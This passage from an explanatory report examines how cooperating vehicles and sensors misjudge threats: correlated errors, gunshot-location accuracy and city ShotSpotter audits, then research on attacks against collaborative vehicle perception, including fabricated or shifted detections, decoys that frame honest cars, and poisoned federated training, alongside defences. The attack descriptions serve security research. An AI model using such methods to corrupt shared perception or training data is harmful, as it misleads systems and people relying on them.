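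If nobody knows how strongly two sensors' errors are related, their agreement that an object is hostile leaves the chance that it is hostile very uncertain. Both sensors could wrongly flag the same harmless object 0 to 5 per cent of the time, and both could flag a hostile one 80 to 90 per cent of the time. If both flag the pickup, the chance that it is hostile could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 100 per cent. Lin derives such limits for groups of receivers with different error rates.

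### Source tags and cautious merging

The most direct remedy for double counting is a source tag recording which sensor made an observation and when. If B forwards A's report with its tag intact, C's software can match it to the copy received from A and count the two as one observation.

Tags take up radio capacity, and one vehicle that strips them off can defeat the system. Merged tracks are a bigger problem because a track built from 50 observations needs 50 tags. If the software drops them to save space, nobody can later separate the part that another vehicle already has. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* recommends that vehicles exchange only what is new in each measurement where possible, which is close to what iRobot's patent proposed. Neither tagging nor exchanging only new information deals with correlated errors. If the same software misreads images from A's camera and B's camera, the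 two reports still carry different tags and contain new measurements.

Covariance intersection is a cautious way to merge estimates whose overlap is unknown. As in iRobot's design, each estimate of the pickup's position comes with its uncertainty as a covariance matrix, P. Ordinary fusion adds the inverses of the two matrices, as if all the information were new. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average of them:

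P⁻¹ = wP₁⁻¹ + (1 − w)P₂⁻¹

The software picks the weight w, between 0 and 1, that minimises the combined uncertainty. Suppose A and B both report the pickup's position with a typical error of 10 metres in every direction. Ordinary fusion reduces the stated error to 7.1 metres, which is wrong if B copied A's estimate, while covariance intersection leaves it at 10 metres.

Covariance intersection can still help when the estimates complement each other. If A's error is 5 metres east to west and 20 metres north to south, and B's is the reverse, the method gives an error of 6.9 metres in both directions. Ordinary fusion would give 4.9 metres. If the two estimates are independent, 4.9 is correct and the team has given up two metres of accuracy unnecessarily.

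In return, covariance intersection never understates the combined error, provided that no vehicle understates its own. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) tested this on artificial drone tracks with steadily higher correlation. Ordinary fusion became increasingly overconfident, while covariance intersection's 95 per cent region contained the true position more than 95 per cent of the time.

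For labels such as "hostile", which have no covariance matrix, software can take a similarly cautious approach by averaging the evidence from several reports instead of multiplying it. Averaging gives the correct 15 per cent for three relays of A's report, but it also gives 15 per cent for three independent reports, when the correct figure is 98 per cent, so the team gains nothing from real agreement. A sensible design would multiply evidence only where tags and different types of sensor give good reason to believe the reports are independent, and average the rest.

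### How records age

Stored records also become outdated. Suppose that every site on a list is correctly labelled at the start and that 2 per cent of sites change use each year. After ten years without revision, about 18 per cent of the entries are wrong (1 − 0.98^10), and after 20 years about a third are. This assumes that the rate is steady and that no site changes back. In a war the rate could be much higher, as soldiers abandon buildings and civilians move into them.

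An old entry can also outweigh new evidence if the software overestimates the list's reliability. Suppose a vehicle's sensor does not flag a site that has been on the list for ten years. If the software assumes that 99 per cent of entries are right, it still puts the chance that the site is hostile at 91 per cent. If it used the true figure of 82 per cent, the result would be 32 per cent.

Regular review limits the problem. If analysts check every site every two years, no more than 4 per cent of entries should be wrong at any time, but a list of 10,000 sites then needs 5,000 checks a year. Automatic expiry takes less work, but it removes entries for real threats along with outdated ones. Looking up the site in a second database helps only if someone checked that entry separately. If both lists copied the same old report, treating their agreement as confirmation again counts one report twice.

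### Early simulations of cooperating munitions

Between 2001 and 2003, researchers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology simulated small flying weapons that search an area together and can each attack once. Few other studies directly compare sharing target reports with not sharing them. The results are old, and they depend on assumed error rates.

*Cooperative Behavior Schemes* (Gillen, 2001) notes that an earlier study by RAND, a US research organisation, found cooperation useful but simulated no harmless objects, so no weapon could attack the wrong thing. Gillen added such objects. When false alarms were rare, sharing target locations improved overall results by about 5 to 7 per cent. When false alarms were common, sharing brought no advantage and often made results worse, because one weapon's false identification drew others away from their own search areas. A redirected weapon might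 still recognise the mistake on arrival, but this became less likely as the false-alarm rate rose.

*Investigation of Cooperative Behavior in Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Dunkel, 2002) distinguished two forms of cooperation. In one, the weapons shared targets and attacked together but relied on a single weapon's identification. In the other, they also had to identify the object together before attacking. The first experiments found no significant rise in false attacks when weapons only shared targets, which suggests that spreading bad information does not always make matters worse.

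Dunkel then revised the experiments to aim for destroying more targets with fewer false attacks. At the highest false-alarm rate, weapons that worked alone made an average of 3.7 false attacks per run and destroyed 1.4 real targets, while weapons that shared identification made 0.4 false attacks and destroyed 1.8 targets. For weapons that shared targets without checking them, false attacks were such a problem that the best setting was never to attack.

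Checking identifications can make weapons less successful when false alarms are rare. With no false alarms, Dunkel's weapons destroyed slightly fewer targets when they identified objects together (1.9 against 2.1), because they spent time on second looks. Jacques found a similar trade-off when a second weapon had to confirm the first one's identification. This raised the chance of success from 20 to 49 per cent when false alarms were frequent, but lowered it from 72 to 70 per cent when they were rare and the warhead was powerful. Gozaydin's *Analysis of Cooperative Behavior for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (2003) reports that cooperation significantly reduced both false attacks and the number of real targets destroyed.

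These figures probably overstate the value of a second look. Jacques treated the two identifications as independent when comparing the options, despite warning against that assumption in general. Dunkel's simulation drew each classification at random, so two weapons were no more likely to share a mistake when they approached from the same side.

### Errors that spread through swarms

When robots keep reacting to one another, one robot's mistake changes what the others do next. In *Bugs with Features* (2025), robots moving as a group each tried to identify neighbours that had broken down, so that faulty robots would not mislead the group. They misclassified between 10 and 20 per cent of their neighbours, and the distortion from these errors "cascades through the swarm".

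Robots can also pick up wrong assumptions from each other. *Adaptive Self-Calibration for Minimalistic Collective Perception by Imperfect Robot Swarms* (2024) tested a method by which robots adjust their assumptions about their own sensors' accuracy. The method improved the group's estimates overall, but some robots replaced correct assumptions with incorrect ones, and it worked less well when half the robots started with wrong assumptions.

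*Perception Uncertainty and Collective Robustness in AI-Driven Swarm UAV Systems* ranks cascading errors among the strongest risks for drone swarms. The ranking uses numerical weights calculated from judgements about which of two risks matters more, so it does not measure how often cascades happen. These three studies show that local mistakes can spread through a group. None of them involved threat labels, so they do not show how far a false "hostile" label would spread before a vehicle with a better view corrected it.

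### What theory cannot supply

The numbers in the farm-road example are invented, and real error rates for deployed teams are not public. Developers applying the same arithmetic to a real team would need to know what share of the objects in its operating area are hostile, each sensor's error rates there, how correlated those errors are, how often reports repeat one another, and how quickly stored records go out of date.

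Developers cannot work out error rates from how often the vehicles agree. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that methods for doing so usually assume independent errors and fail when models share them. Contradictions are more useful, because a model that outputs both a claim and its opposite must be wrong about one of them. Counting the contradictions that two models share gives a lower bound on their shared error. This count misses consistent errors, such as every vehicle always identifying the farmer's pickup as hostile.

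That leaves tests on objects whose true identity is known, and each test needs many objects. If two sensors each flag 5 per cent of harmless objects independently, both should flag the same one only once in 400. By a rule Gottschalk and colleagues use, testers would need about 1,200 harmless objects with no shared errors to show with 95 per cent confidence that the shared error rate is below that level. The test objects would also have to match local traffic.

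Even a good measurement may soon be out of date, because the correlation changes with light, weather and traffic. It might be 0.2 on a clear day among vehicles of many kinds, and 0.8 at dusk in a town full of white pickups. With the sensors in the example, two flags would mean a 41 per cent chance that the vehicle was hostile on the clear day and an 18 per cent chance at dusk, but the operator's display would show 77 per cent both times.

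## Measurements of systems that trace gunfire to its source

Engineers and city auditors have measured how well sensors trace a gunshot to its source, which is one part of the vehicles' task. Most of their figures come from microphones on rooftops and poles, which stay still and have no engine beside them.

A gunfire report can contain three claims: someone fired a shot, the shot came from a certain place, and a certain person or vehicle fired it. Microphones and cameras can provide evidence of the shot and the place. Identifying the shooter requires further evidence, such as a witness or a video of the gun firing. A's entry about the pickup contains all three claims, although A's microphones registered only a bang and a direction.

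### How sensors locate a shot

Gas bursting from a gun barrel makes a loud bang called the muzzle blast, which travels at the speed of sound, about 343 metres a second on a mild day. The blast typically lasts less than 7 milliseconds, according to *Impulsive Sound Detection by a Novel Energy Formula* (2017), but a distant microphone also picks up reflections and may have no direct path to the gun.

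A bullet that flies faster than sound also produces a shock wave, heard as a sharp crack. *Sound of Guns* (2020) describes it as a very important source of information for locating a sniper in open country. If a bullet averages 800 metres a second and passes close to a microphone 300 metres from the gun, the crack arrives after about 0.4 seconds and the muzzle blast after about 0.9. Software can calculate the distance to the gun from the gap between them. Because the crack comes from a point along the bullet's path, a detector that misclassified it as the muzzle blast could point well away from the gun. Bullets slower than sound, which many pistols fire, make no crack.

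The burning propellant also gives off a flash that shows up best in infrared. Light arrives almost instantly, so a one-second delay between flash and bang means the gun is 343 metres away. The camera needs a clear view of the muzzle or, in Lockheed Martin's design, of the bullet's hot trail.

With several sensors, software can locate a shot from sound alone. If two vehicles each measure the direction of the sound, the shot came from near the point where the two lines cross. The other method compares arrival times. If vehicle A registers the bang a tenth of a second before vehicle B, the gun is about 34 metres closer to A than to B. The points that fit this difference form a curve on the map. The arrival time at a third vehicle, C, gives a second curve, and the gun should be where the curves meet.

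Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues explain in *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (2021) that locating a gunshot on a flat map from arrival times usually takes at least three sensors. With four, software can detect that an arrival time is wrong, because each set of three gives a different location. With five or more, it can identify the wrong time and discard it. A team of only three vehicles could not tell from arrival times alone that one of them had timed an echo.

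### How location errors grow

A 2-degree error in direction puts the estimated source about 17 metres off at a range of 500 metres, which can place it in the next building, and 35 metres off at a kilometre.

A direction from a second vehicle helps most when the vehicles are far apart. If A and B are each 500 metres from the gun and their lines of sight cross at a right angle, errors of 2 degrees shift the estimated position by at most about 25 metres. If they are still 500 metres from the gun but only 100 metres apart, their lines of sight are nearly parallel, and the same errors could put the gun anywhere from 370 to 770 metres away.

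Errors in a sensor's tilt and heading can cause much of the error in the gunshot direction it measures. Wang, Mukhopadhyay and Alouini (2026), in *A Distributed Microphone Network for Real-Time Gunshot Detection and Localization*, tested four units designed to catch poachers, each with six microphones. They played recorded gunshots through a loudspeaker about 35 metres away. The measured directions were wrong by 3 to 9 degrees, largely because uneven ground and compass errors had left the units slightly misaligned. After they calibrated each unit with a sound from a known position, the error stayed below 2.5 degrees. In one layout, calibration cut the average location error from 12.0 to 6.4 metres.

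A fixed unit needs this calibration only once, but a vehicle tilts and turns all the time, so it has to measure its exact heading at the moment of the shot. At 500 metres, an error of 3 to 9 degrees would misplace the source by 26 to 79 metres.

Location error also grew with the size of the area, averaging less than 6.5 metres when the four units surrounded about 2.5 hectares and less than 15 metres when they surrounded 4.9 hectares. A loudspeaker does not produce a bullet's shock wave or send sound out the way a gun does, so these figures may not apply to live fire.

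Wind adds errors that better microphones cannot remove. It carries sound along with it and, upwind of the gun, bends the sound upwards, which can leave a zone where sensors pick up nothing.

### Echoes, fireworks and several shooters

An echo that arrives a tenth of a second after the direct sound has travelled 34 metres further, so software that uses the echo's arrival time will put the gun in the wrong place. Each sensor in ShotSpotter, the network of street microphones that Calhoun and colleagues studied, receives different echoes, but the direct sounds all fit one location. The software therefore looks for the largest set of arrival times that fit one location and discards the rest.

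Here pooling does correct errors, because echoes mislead each sensor differently. It works only if the network shares arrival times and not just labels.

Comparing sensors does little to distinguish a firework from a gunshot. Every microphone picks up the same real bang, and together they can locate it very accurately, but their agreement adds little evidence that it was a gunshot.

The software has to recognise the sound of a gunshot to tell it from other noises. Wang and colleagues tested their software on 138 gunshots and 140 other sounds. It missed 25 of the gunshots and labelled 17 of the other sounds as gunfire. About 87 per cent of its gunshot labels were right, but that share would fall sharply wherever other bangs are much more common than shots.

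ShotSpotter's recognition software was trained on recordings that people had labelled by ear. Calhoun and colleagues note that usually no shell casing or video exists to check such a label against, and they expect some of the training data to be wrong.

The task is even harder when there are several shooters. If two people fire within a second of each other, the software may match A's recording of one shot with B's recording of the other and compute a location where nobody fired. In a firefight, the team's own guns would add to the confusion.

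### A live-fire test in Pittsburgh

The most detailed public test with real guns took place in December 2018, when Pittsburgh police fired 324 rounds from three handguns at nine places in the city. ShotSpotter detected all 162 single shots and bursts, and located 96.9 per cent of them to within 25 metres. Calhoun and colleagues, who analysed the results, worked for ShotSpotter and held a stake in it.

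Conditions were good because the night was still, the trees were bare and the network had an unusually high density of sensors, with a median of ten contributing to each location. When the analysts simulated thinner networks, six sensors were enough to locate 96.3 per cent of incidents to within 15 metres, provided the sensors surrounded the gun. A team of vehicles on one road would usually not surround the gun, because it would be off to one side.

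The network's height estimates were much less accurate. The typical error was 17.8 metres, or about six storeys, so the estimates could not have shown which floor of a building a shot came from.

The police set off no fireworks for comparison. The test therefore measured missed shots and wrong locations, but not false alarms.

### What city audits found

In daily use, a ShotSpotter employee listens to the sounds the software flags, and police go to the location of each alert the employee approves. Three city audits examined what officers found there, and each measured success differently.

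The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department’s Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) counted alerts that ended in a police report of a crime likely to involve a gun. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department’s Oversight* (2024) used police records of confirmed shootings. New York police confirm an alert if they find a gun, ballistic evidence, video, an eyewitness or a victim, if they make an arrest at the scene, or if someone calls 911 to report a shooting. The Pittsburgh City Controller's *Department of Public Safety ShotSpotter System* (2025) compared the recorded outcomes of alerts with those of 911 calls about gunfire.

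| City and period | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chicago, January 2020 to May 2021 | Evidence of a gun crime | 4,556 of 50,176 alerts (9.1%), or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome |
| New York, July and September 2022 | Confirmed shooting | 20% and 17% of alerts |
| New York, January to June 2023 | Confirmed shooting | 8% to 13% of alerts, depending on the month |
| Pittsburgh, alerts | Recorded outcome | 25% unfounded, 16% led to a report, under 1% to an arrest |
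| Pittsburgh, 911 calls | Recorded outcome | 24% unfounded, 14% led to a report, under 1% to an arrest |

The Pittsburgh auditors concluded that alerts were as productive as calls, with 63 per cent of alerts and 61 per cent of calls leading to a useful result. But they counted "no report needed" as productive, and that outcome made up 45 per cent of both. The comparison still suggests that residents who hear a bang are about as likely as ShotSpotter to send police to a scene with nothing to find.

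Chicago's percentage partly reflects how the city recorded alerts. The inspectors included more than 8,000 alerts that the city had marked as duplicates, which could lower the percentage if several alerts concerned one shooting. Of the alerts with a recorded outcome, officers closed about 70 per cent under "other police service", a code that does not show what made the noise.

### Why an unconfirmed alert may still be correct

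In June 2023, New York police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 as shootings and judged 47 to be unfounded, for example because the noise came from firecrackers. For the remaining 771, they found no evidence either way.

Some of those 771 alerts were probably for real shots. A revolver keeps its spent casings, a shooter can pick casings up, and a bullet that hits nobody may leave no trace that an officer can find at night. If the reported location is off by 25 metres, officers may search the wrong yard. Between 13 and 95 per cent of the month's alerts were correct, depending on how many of the 771 were for real shots.

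Even that range assumes that the police classified the other alerts correctly. A 911 call counted as confirmation, but the caller may have heard the same firecracker that triggered the alert. Of the 122 confirmed shootings, 89 had a matching call. The audit does not give the number of those 89 that had no other evidence.

The police department replied that its count covers only what officers find at the scene and that later investigation may confirm more shootings, but it keeps no record of those confirmations. SoundThinking, which owns ShotSpotter, argued that the audit used the wrong metrics, Smart Cities Dive reported. Bratton, Morial and Clark (2024) called on officials to use every available tool against a rise in shootings in the company's published reply, *SoundThinking Dispatches NYC Comptroller Report’s Misleading Assertions on ShotSpotter*.

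ShotSpotter's best-known figure is an accuracy of 97 per cent. Edgeworth Analytics' *Shotspotter 2022 Accuracy Study* (2022), which the company commissioned, gives a similar figure of 97.59 per cent for 2019 and 2020. ShotSpotter identifies errors by reviewing possible mistakes that its clients report, so an alert that nobody questions counts as correct. Officers who find an empty street may have no reason to report an error, since they cannot know that there was no shot.

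New York's contract had a similar weakness. It required ShotSpotter to detect 90 per cent of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire and locate it to within 25 metres. The score was the number of alerts divided by alerts plus missed shootings, so false alerts raised it. In Manhattan in February 2022, ShotSpotter sent 105 alerts and missed 30 shootings, for a score of 78 per cent. Another 165 false alerts would have raised it to 90 per cent. The Comptroller's office later objected in *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* that the contract gave the company a strong incentive to overreport.

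The score also doesn't show how many real shootings the system detected. In the months the auditors sampled, the highest share of alerts confirmed as shootings was 20 per cent. If the same share of those 105 alerts were confirmed, ShotSpotter would have detected 21 confirmed shootings and missed 30. This estimate is rough, because the share comes from another month and the whole city, but it is far from the perfect detection in Pittsburgh's test. The company blamed noise, building density and the type of construction in Harlem for its Manhattan results, and said that it had moved and replaced sensors. Scores in all five boroughs were above 90 per cent in the first half of 2023.

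Cities are still divided over the technology. Detroit's council renewed its ShotSpotter contract by five votes to four in June 2026 (WRGA, *Detroit City Council narrowly votes to renew ShotSpotter gunshot detection contract*, 2026). In November, Chicago's council gave the city's procurement chief 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay (Lum, *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*, 2026). Phoenix renewed a rival system, FireFLY, in December. *Phoenix renews $6M contract for controversial gunshot detection tech* (Buchanan, 2026) cites a police evaluation in which response times in the areas covered fell from 18 to 12 minutes. It also cites two 2026 reviews of research that found no consistent reduction in crime and no evidence of improved public safety. These findings concern the effects of the alerts, not their accuracy, and a system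 that is often wrong could still speed up responses.

### Military detectors and Ukraine's listening network

*Denoising by neural network for muzzle blast detection* (2025), which describes work at the detector manufacturer ACOEM, reports that a detector can usually estimate the shooter's distance and direction well by using the shock wave and the muzzle blast together. On a military vehicle, engine noise often hides the muzzle blast, so the detector misses more blasts, raises more false alarms and puts the shooter in the wrong place more often. Figures measured on quiet rooftops are therefore likely to be too optimistic for a team of moving vehicles.

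Some trials have gone better. In the 2000s, engineers at Vanderbilt University built a network of microphones worn on soldiers' helmets, and the US Army's Aberdeen Test Center tested it with live fire. The network estimated a bullet's path to within about one degree and usually identified its calibre. It also identified the weapon almost every time for four of the six guns in the trial. Knowing the weapon may still not show which side fired, since Russian and Ukrainian soldiers both carry Kalashnikov rifles.

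The Army Research Laboratory led a programme that combined acoustic, infrared, radar, seismic and other sensors. By 2010 it had run a field experiment with sensors on soldiers, ground vehicles, drones and helicopters. The researchers expected networking the sensors to reduce false alarms, but their public summary gives no error rates.

Ukraine has the largest known acoustic network in combat, but it detects drones instead of gunshots. Thousands of cheap microphones pick up the engines of Russian attack drones, and the network sends the drones' tracks to mobile gun crews. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that Ukraine had shot down 80 of the 84 drones in one attack. This is strong evidence that the tracks were useful, though other sensors may have contributed. The figure does not measure how often the network reports a drone that isn't there.

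Tracking a drone is also easier in some ways than tracing a shot. A drone's engine runs continuously, so each new microphone can correct the track, whereas a single shot gives the network one chance to locate it. Civilian air traffic in Ukraine stopped in 2022, which removed most of the harmless aircraft that a network could mistake for a threat, although Ukraine's own drones can sound similar. But a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour moves almost 150 metres in the time its sound takes to reach a microphone a kilometre away.

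### From a location to a shooter

A location that meets New York's 25-metre standard can still point to the wrong vehicle. On the farm road, an error of that size could confuse the pickup with the tractor. On a city street, 25 metres in each direction covers about eight cars parked along one side of the street.

The shooter may also have left by the time an alert arrives. New York's alerts took an average of 43 seconds to reach the police, and a van at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 600 metres in that time. A vehicle team could send its reports much faster, but a shooter can step behind a wall in a second or two. Calhoun and colleagues state that locating a shot from arrival times cannot identify the shooter.

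Chicago's records give some idea of how often people near an alert are armed. Inspectors matched 1,056 alerts to reports of officers stopping someone, and the officers recovered at least one gun in 152 of those cases, or 14 per cent. The percentage is only a rough measure, because finding a gun does not prove that its owner fired it, and some shooters may have thrown theirs away. In one case, officers responding to an alert for a single shot stopped a man as he walked out from beside a building. They arrested him for drug possession, and he faced no gun charge.

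Past alerts also influenced how officers treated people when there was no new shot. The inspectors read a sample of 72 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but did not match a specific alert by number. In ten of them, officers cited the frequency of alerts in the area as part of their reason for stopping or searching someone. The inspectors could find only one arrest that resulted from those ten stops.

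A vehicle team could make the same mistake if it treated every gunfire report as evidence that a place is dangerous. If fireworks in one farmyard set off ten gunfire reports, the software might become more likely to label the next pickup truck there hostile, even if nobody had ever fired a gun in the yard.

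## Experiments with false reports and poisoned data

Echoes and fireworks mislead a network by accident, but an adversary can do so deliberately. In data fabrication, a malicious or captured member sends the network false live reports. Poisoning corrupts stored records or training data and acts more slowly.

Most experiments on data fabrication use connected cars. These cars share raw laser scans, finished detections such as "car at this position", or features, which are the numbers that recognition software computes from a scan and then uses to produce a detection. Finished detections are closest to a military team's threat labels, but none of these experiments tests how a false "hostile" label would spread.

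### One dishonest car

In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker full control of one car in a group of three to five. The attacker could send any data from that car but could not alter other cars' messages or break their encryption. The attacker tried to make one victim detect a car that did not exist, or miss one that did, at a chosen spot within 30 metres. The team ran 300 simulated scenes for each kind of attack.

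When the cars shared raw scans or features, the attack succeeded in 86 to 99 per cent of scenes. When they shared finished detections, inventing a car worked in 98.7 per cent of scenes, because the attacker only had to add an entry to a list. Hiding a car worked in only 0.3 per cent, because the merged list follows an "any" rule and keeps an object as long as one honest car reports it. In a pool with this rule, a captured vehicle could easily add a false threat but could rarely erase a real one.

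The team also recorded data from three real cars on a test track and replayed it with false data added. In one replayed scene, a nonexistent vehicle appeared in 76 per cent of frames over five seconds, and the victim's driving software stopped to give way to it. In another, the software pulled out in front of a real vehicle that the attacker had hidden, and reported a collision.

As a defence, Zhang and colleagues had each car share a map that marks the ground around it as free, occupied or unknown. Software raises an alert if a detected car stands on ground that another car's map marks as free, or if something occupies the road where the shared picture shows no object. They report that this caught 91.5 per cent of attacks in simulation, with false alarms below 3 per cent. Their results for individual types of attack are lower, between 81 and 84 per cent.

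The check works only if at least one honest car can see the spot. This was rarely a problem on the simulated roads, where honest cars' maps covered 95.6 per cent of the area within 30 metres of the victim. Military vehicles often spread out to search different areas, so their views would overlap less. On the farm road, B is behind a rise, and if a barn also blocks C's view of the pickup, no other car can contradict A's report.

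The maps don't record allegiance either. If A labels the farmer's pickup hostile, B's and C's maps still show the same ground as occupied, so the software finds no conflict.

Even a correct alert doesn't identify which car sent the false data. A majority vote can identify it if the cars sending accurate data outnumber those sending false data. But an attacker can send the false data only to the victim, so the other cars receive nothing unusual to vote on.

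### Small shifts in position

Zhang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, tested an attack that slightly shifts the reported position of a real car. The attacker again controlled one member with a valid identity. An invented car on empty ground clearly conflicts with a map of free and occupied ground, but a false position half a metre from the true one still overlaps most of the real car, so the map shows almost nothing wrong.

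In simulation, shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres moved the victim's detection towards the false position in 94 to 98 per cent of cases. The detection overlapped well with the false position in 75 to 94 per cent of cases. In recorded traffic from real cars, the two figures were 86 and 76 per cent.

One small shift does little harm, but over several frames the victim's tracking software registers the shifts as sideways movement and may predict that the neighbouring car is about to change lanes. Shifts of up to half a metre per frame typically produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres, which grew to between 3 and 5 metres in the predicted path.

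The attack counted as dangerous when the software predicted that another car would come within 3 metres, close enough to trigger emergency braking. This happened in up to 50 per cent of simulated scenarios, but in only 7 to 11 per cent of those from recorded traffic, or three to five of about 45. The victim could not react in these tests because its movements came from a recording.

The team therefore added driving-simulator runs in which the attacked vehicle could respond. It braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and slowed by an average of 11.7 kilometres an hour. In 4 of 10 other runs, it braked dangerously late for a stopped vehicle that the attacker had made appear to be outside its lane.

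Existing defences detected at most 13 per cent of the multi-frame attacks in simulation. Zhang, Zhang and Mao proposed a defence that compares the cars' data about each nearby object separately instead of averaging over the whole scene. It detected 58 to 84 per cent of the attacks, at a setting that also flagged 5 per cent of normal cases. In recorded traffic, it detected about half.

A half-metre shift would not move a hostile label from the pickup to a tractor 25 metres away. It could matter in a car park or a queue at a checkpoint, where vehicles stand close enough for two tracks to swap identities.

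### Defences based on agreement

Most current defences look for members that disagree with the rest. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one such defence, ROBOSAC. A car running ROBOSAC combines data from random subsets of its partners and compares each result with its own detections until it finds a subset that agrees. ROBOSAC needs an estimate of how likely partners are to be malicious, while *CP-uniGuard* (2025) presents a method that doesn't need this estimate. *CP-Guard+* (2025) compares the shared features instead of the final detections.

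*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) describes a system that gives each member a trust score between 0 and 1 and reduces the influence of members with low scores. A car gains trust by reporting the objects it should be able to detect, and loses trust by missing one or reporting something that the others contradict. The software uses each car's laser scan to work out which areas the car could not observe, so a car does not lose trust for missing a pedestrian behind a lorry. In simulation, MATE identified compromised members with nearly 90 per cent accuracy. US Navy and Air Force research offices partly funded the work.

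Several of these methods treat the car's own data as trustworthy. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *All Vehicles Can Lie* and compared each new picture of the scene with the previous one. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between consecutive pictures was about 0.8 in normal traffic but rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

When two cars in a simulated group of five were malicious, the group's detection score fell from 81 to 17 out of 100, well below the 56 scored by a car that shared nothing. The defence raised the group's score to 69. It identified every malicious car but also wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the honest ones as malicious.

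This method depends on a correct first picture and a large change when the attack begins, so it would probably miss a half-metre shift. It also slows down as the group grows. It took two to four frames to identify the culprits with five cars, but up to 500 frames with 20, which is 50 seconds at ten frames a second.

In *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared four defences, including their own, SABER, on 688 simulated cases. In the cases below, the cars shared features, and the attacker tried to hide or invent one object for ten frames while reporting everything else correctly.

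| Defence | Honest cars flagged before any attack | Attackers caught when hiding an object | Attackers caught when inventing an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROBOSAC | 0–3% | 4% | 2% |
| LUCIA | 25–27% | 30% | 27% |
| MATE | 22–28% | 95% | 34% |
| SABER | 0–1% | 86% | 88% |

LUCIA, which compares shared features, flagged these attackers about as often as it flagged honest cars. It did far better against a cruder attack that altered features across the whole scene, catching 91 per cent.

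MATE combines the evidence about all objects into one score per car. A car that reports 20 objects correctly and one falsely can therefore keep a good score. SABER keeps a separate score for each suspicious combination of car and object, and the car's lowest score limits its overall trust.

SABER also leaves out a car's own reports when it judges that car, which prevents an attacker from deliberately having its report counted twice. When the team let the suspect's reports count as evidence for the disputed object in tests with finished detections, the share of attackers caught inventing an object fell from 100 per cent to zero. Changing the threshold could restore detection, but this caused more false alarms than the full version did.

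False accusations are a serious problem even with the better methods. Suppose one vehicle in a team of ten has been captured and adds an invented object to a shared list of finished detections. At the rates Liu and colleagues measured, SABER would flag the captured vehicle and an average of 0.5 honest vehicles. About two in three flagged vehicles would therefore be captured ones, compared with about one in nine for MATE.

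SABER may also react too late to an attack that lasts only one or two frames, and an attacker who keeps switching targets leaves little evidence about each one. If only one honest vehicle can observe the disputed object, the dispute may remain unresolved.

### Decoys and honest disagreement

These defences assume that a car which disagrees with its partners is probably lying or faulty. The same team, Liu, Wang and colleagues, tested that assumption in *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026). The attacker places a decoy on the road that laser scanners detect from some directions but not others, and does this without controlling any member of the network or sending any messages. One honest car then reports empty road where its partners report an object, and the defence blames that car.

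In the worst simulated case, MATE wrongly penalised the chosen car in 88 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent when an ordinary car stood in the decoy's place. In recorded real traffic, the figures were 55 and 28 per cent. The 28 per cent rate suggests that MATE penalises many honest cars on real roads even when nobody is trying to mislead it.

ROBOSAC was much harder to mislead because it compares whole scenes, so one disputed object barely changes the result. For the same reason, it missed nearly all the attackers who hid or invented a single object. A defence that reacts strongly to one disputed object catches more attackers, but attackers can also more easily make it flag an honest member.

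When the team left one honest, useful car out of the simulated groups throughout, detection scores fell by 5 to 11 points. The attack lowered them less, by up to 6 points, because the defences did not exclude the car in every frame.

The attacker in this experiment needed detailed knowledge of the recognition software, the defence and its thresholds. The team built full-size prototypes of two simplified decoys, and scans from a real laser scanner showed the intended effect. The evidence that decoys turn the defences against honest cars comes from simulation and recorded traffic.

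To reduce wrongful penalties, Liu and colleagues had each car mark the areas where its own data looked doubtful, so that the others would leave those areas out of the trust calculation. In the worst case, this cut wrongful penalties from 88 to 29 per cent of scenarios. It may also discard some of the evidence against a car that deliberately sends false reports. Still, recording a disagreement is often better than settling it too early. If vehicle A reports a man with a rifle and vehicle B reports a man with a rake, it is more important for an operator to know that the reports conflict than to know which vehicle has the higher trust score.

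### Poisoned updates and poisoned images

A false live report usually disappears soon after the attacker stops sending it, but poisoned training data can cause errors until developers retrain or replace the model.

In federated training, which militaries are considering, vehicles share model updates instead of raw data. The server that averages the updates therefore cannot check the images for false labels, which gives an attacker one way to corrupt the model.

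A simple average gives one member too much influence. Suppose four honest vehicles send adjustments of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one number in the model, and a captured fifth vehicle sends 50. The average is 10.8, but the median, or middle value, is still 1.0. Many defences use the median or reject outliers in some other way, but they are less effective against false adjustments that stay close to the honest ones.

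The damage depends partly on the share of corrupted members. *XFED* (2026) tested malicious members that did not coordinate. Under a defence called SignGuard, a measure of the damage to the shared model rose from 22 when 5 per cent of members were malicious to 73 when 20 per cent were, which left the model nearly unusable. FLTrust, which relies on a small set of trusted data held by the server, was the only defence in the comparison that worked at every share of malicious members. The experiment did not use vehicle data.

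*Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) measured the effect of poisoned data in a vehicle network whose members jointly trained software to detect abnormal activity. The attackers fully poisoned the training data of one of three groups of top-ranked members. Average accuracy was 74 per cent when they poisoned the smallest group, 66 per cent with the middle group and 53 per cent with the largest. When they poisoned the middle group and also jammed the smallest, as an enemy in the field may well do, accuracy fell to 48 per cent.

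Other shared models stayed accurate even when a large share of their members were corrupted. In *BRFID* (2026), three members trained a system to detect network intrusions, and one of them mislabelled up to 60 per cent of its data. The shared model's accuracy barely changed, although it had no special defence. The accuracy of the attacker's own model fell from 99.96 to 84.33 per cent, which would make that member easy to identify. *FIDELIS* (2025) used a separate model to check each update before accepting it, and the shared model still classified images accurately when up to 35 per cent of members were malicious.

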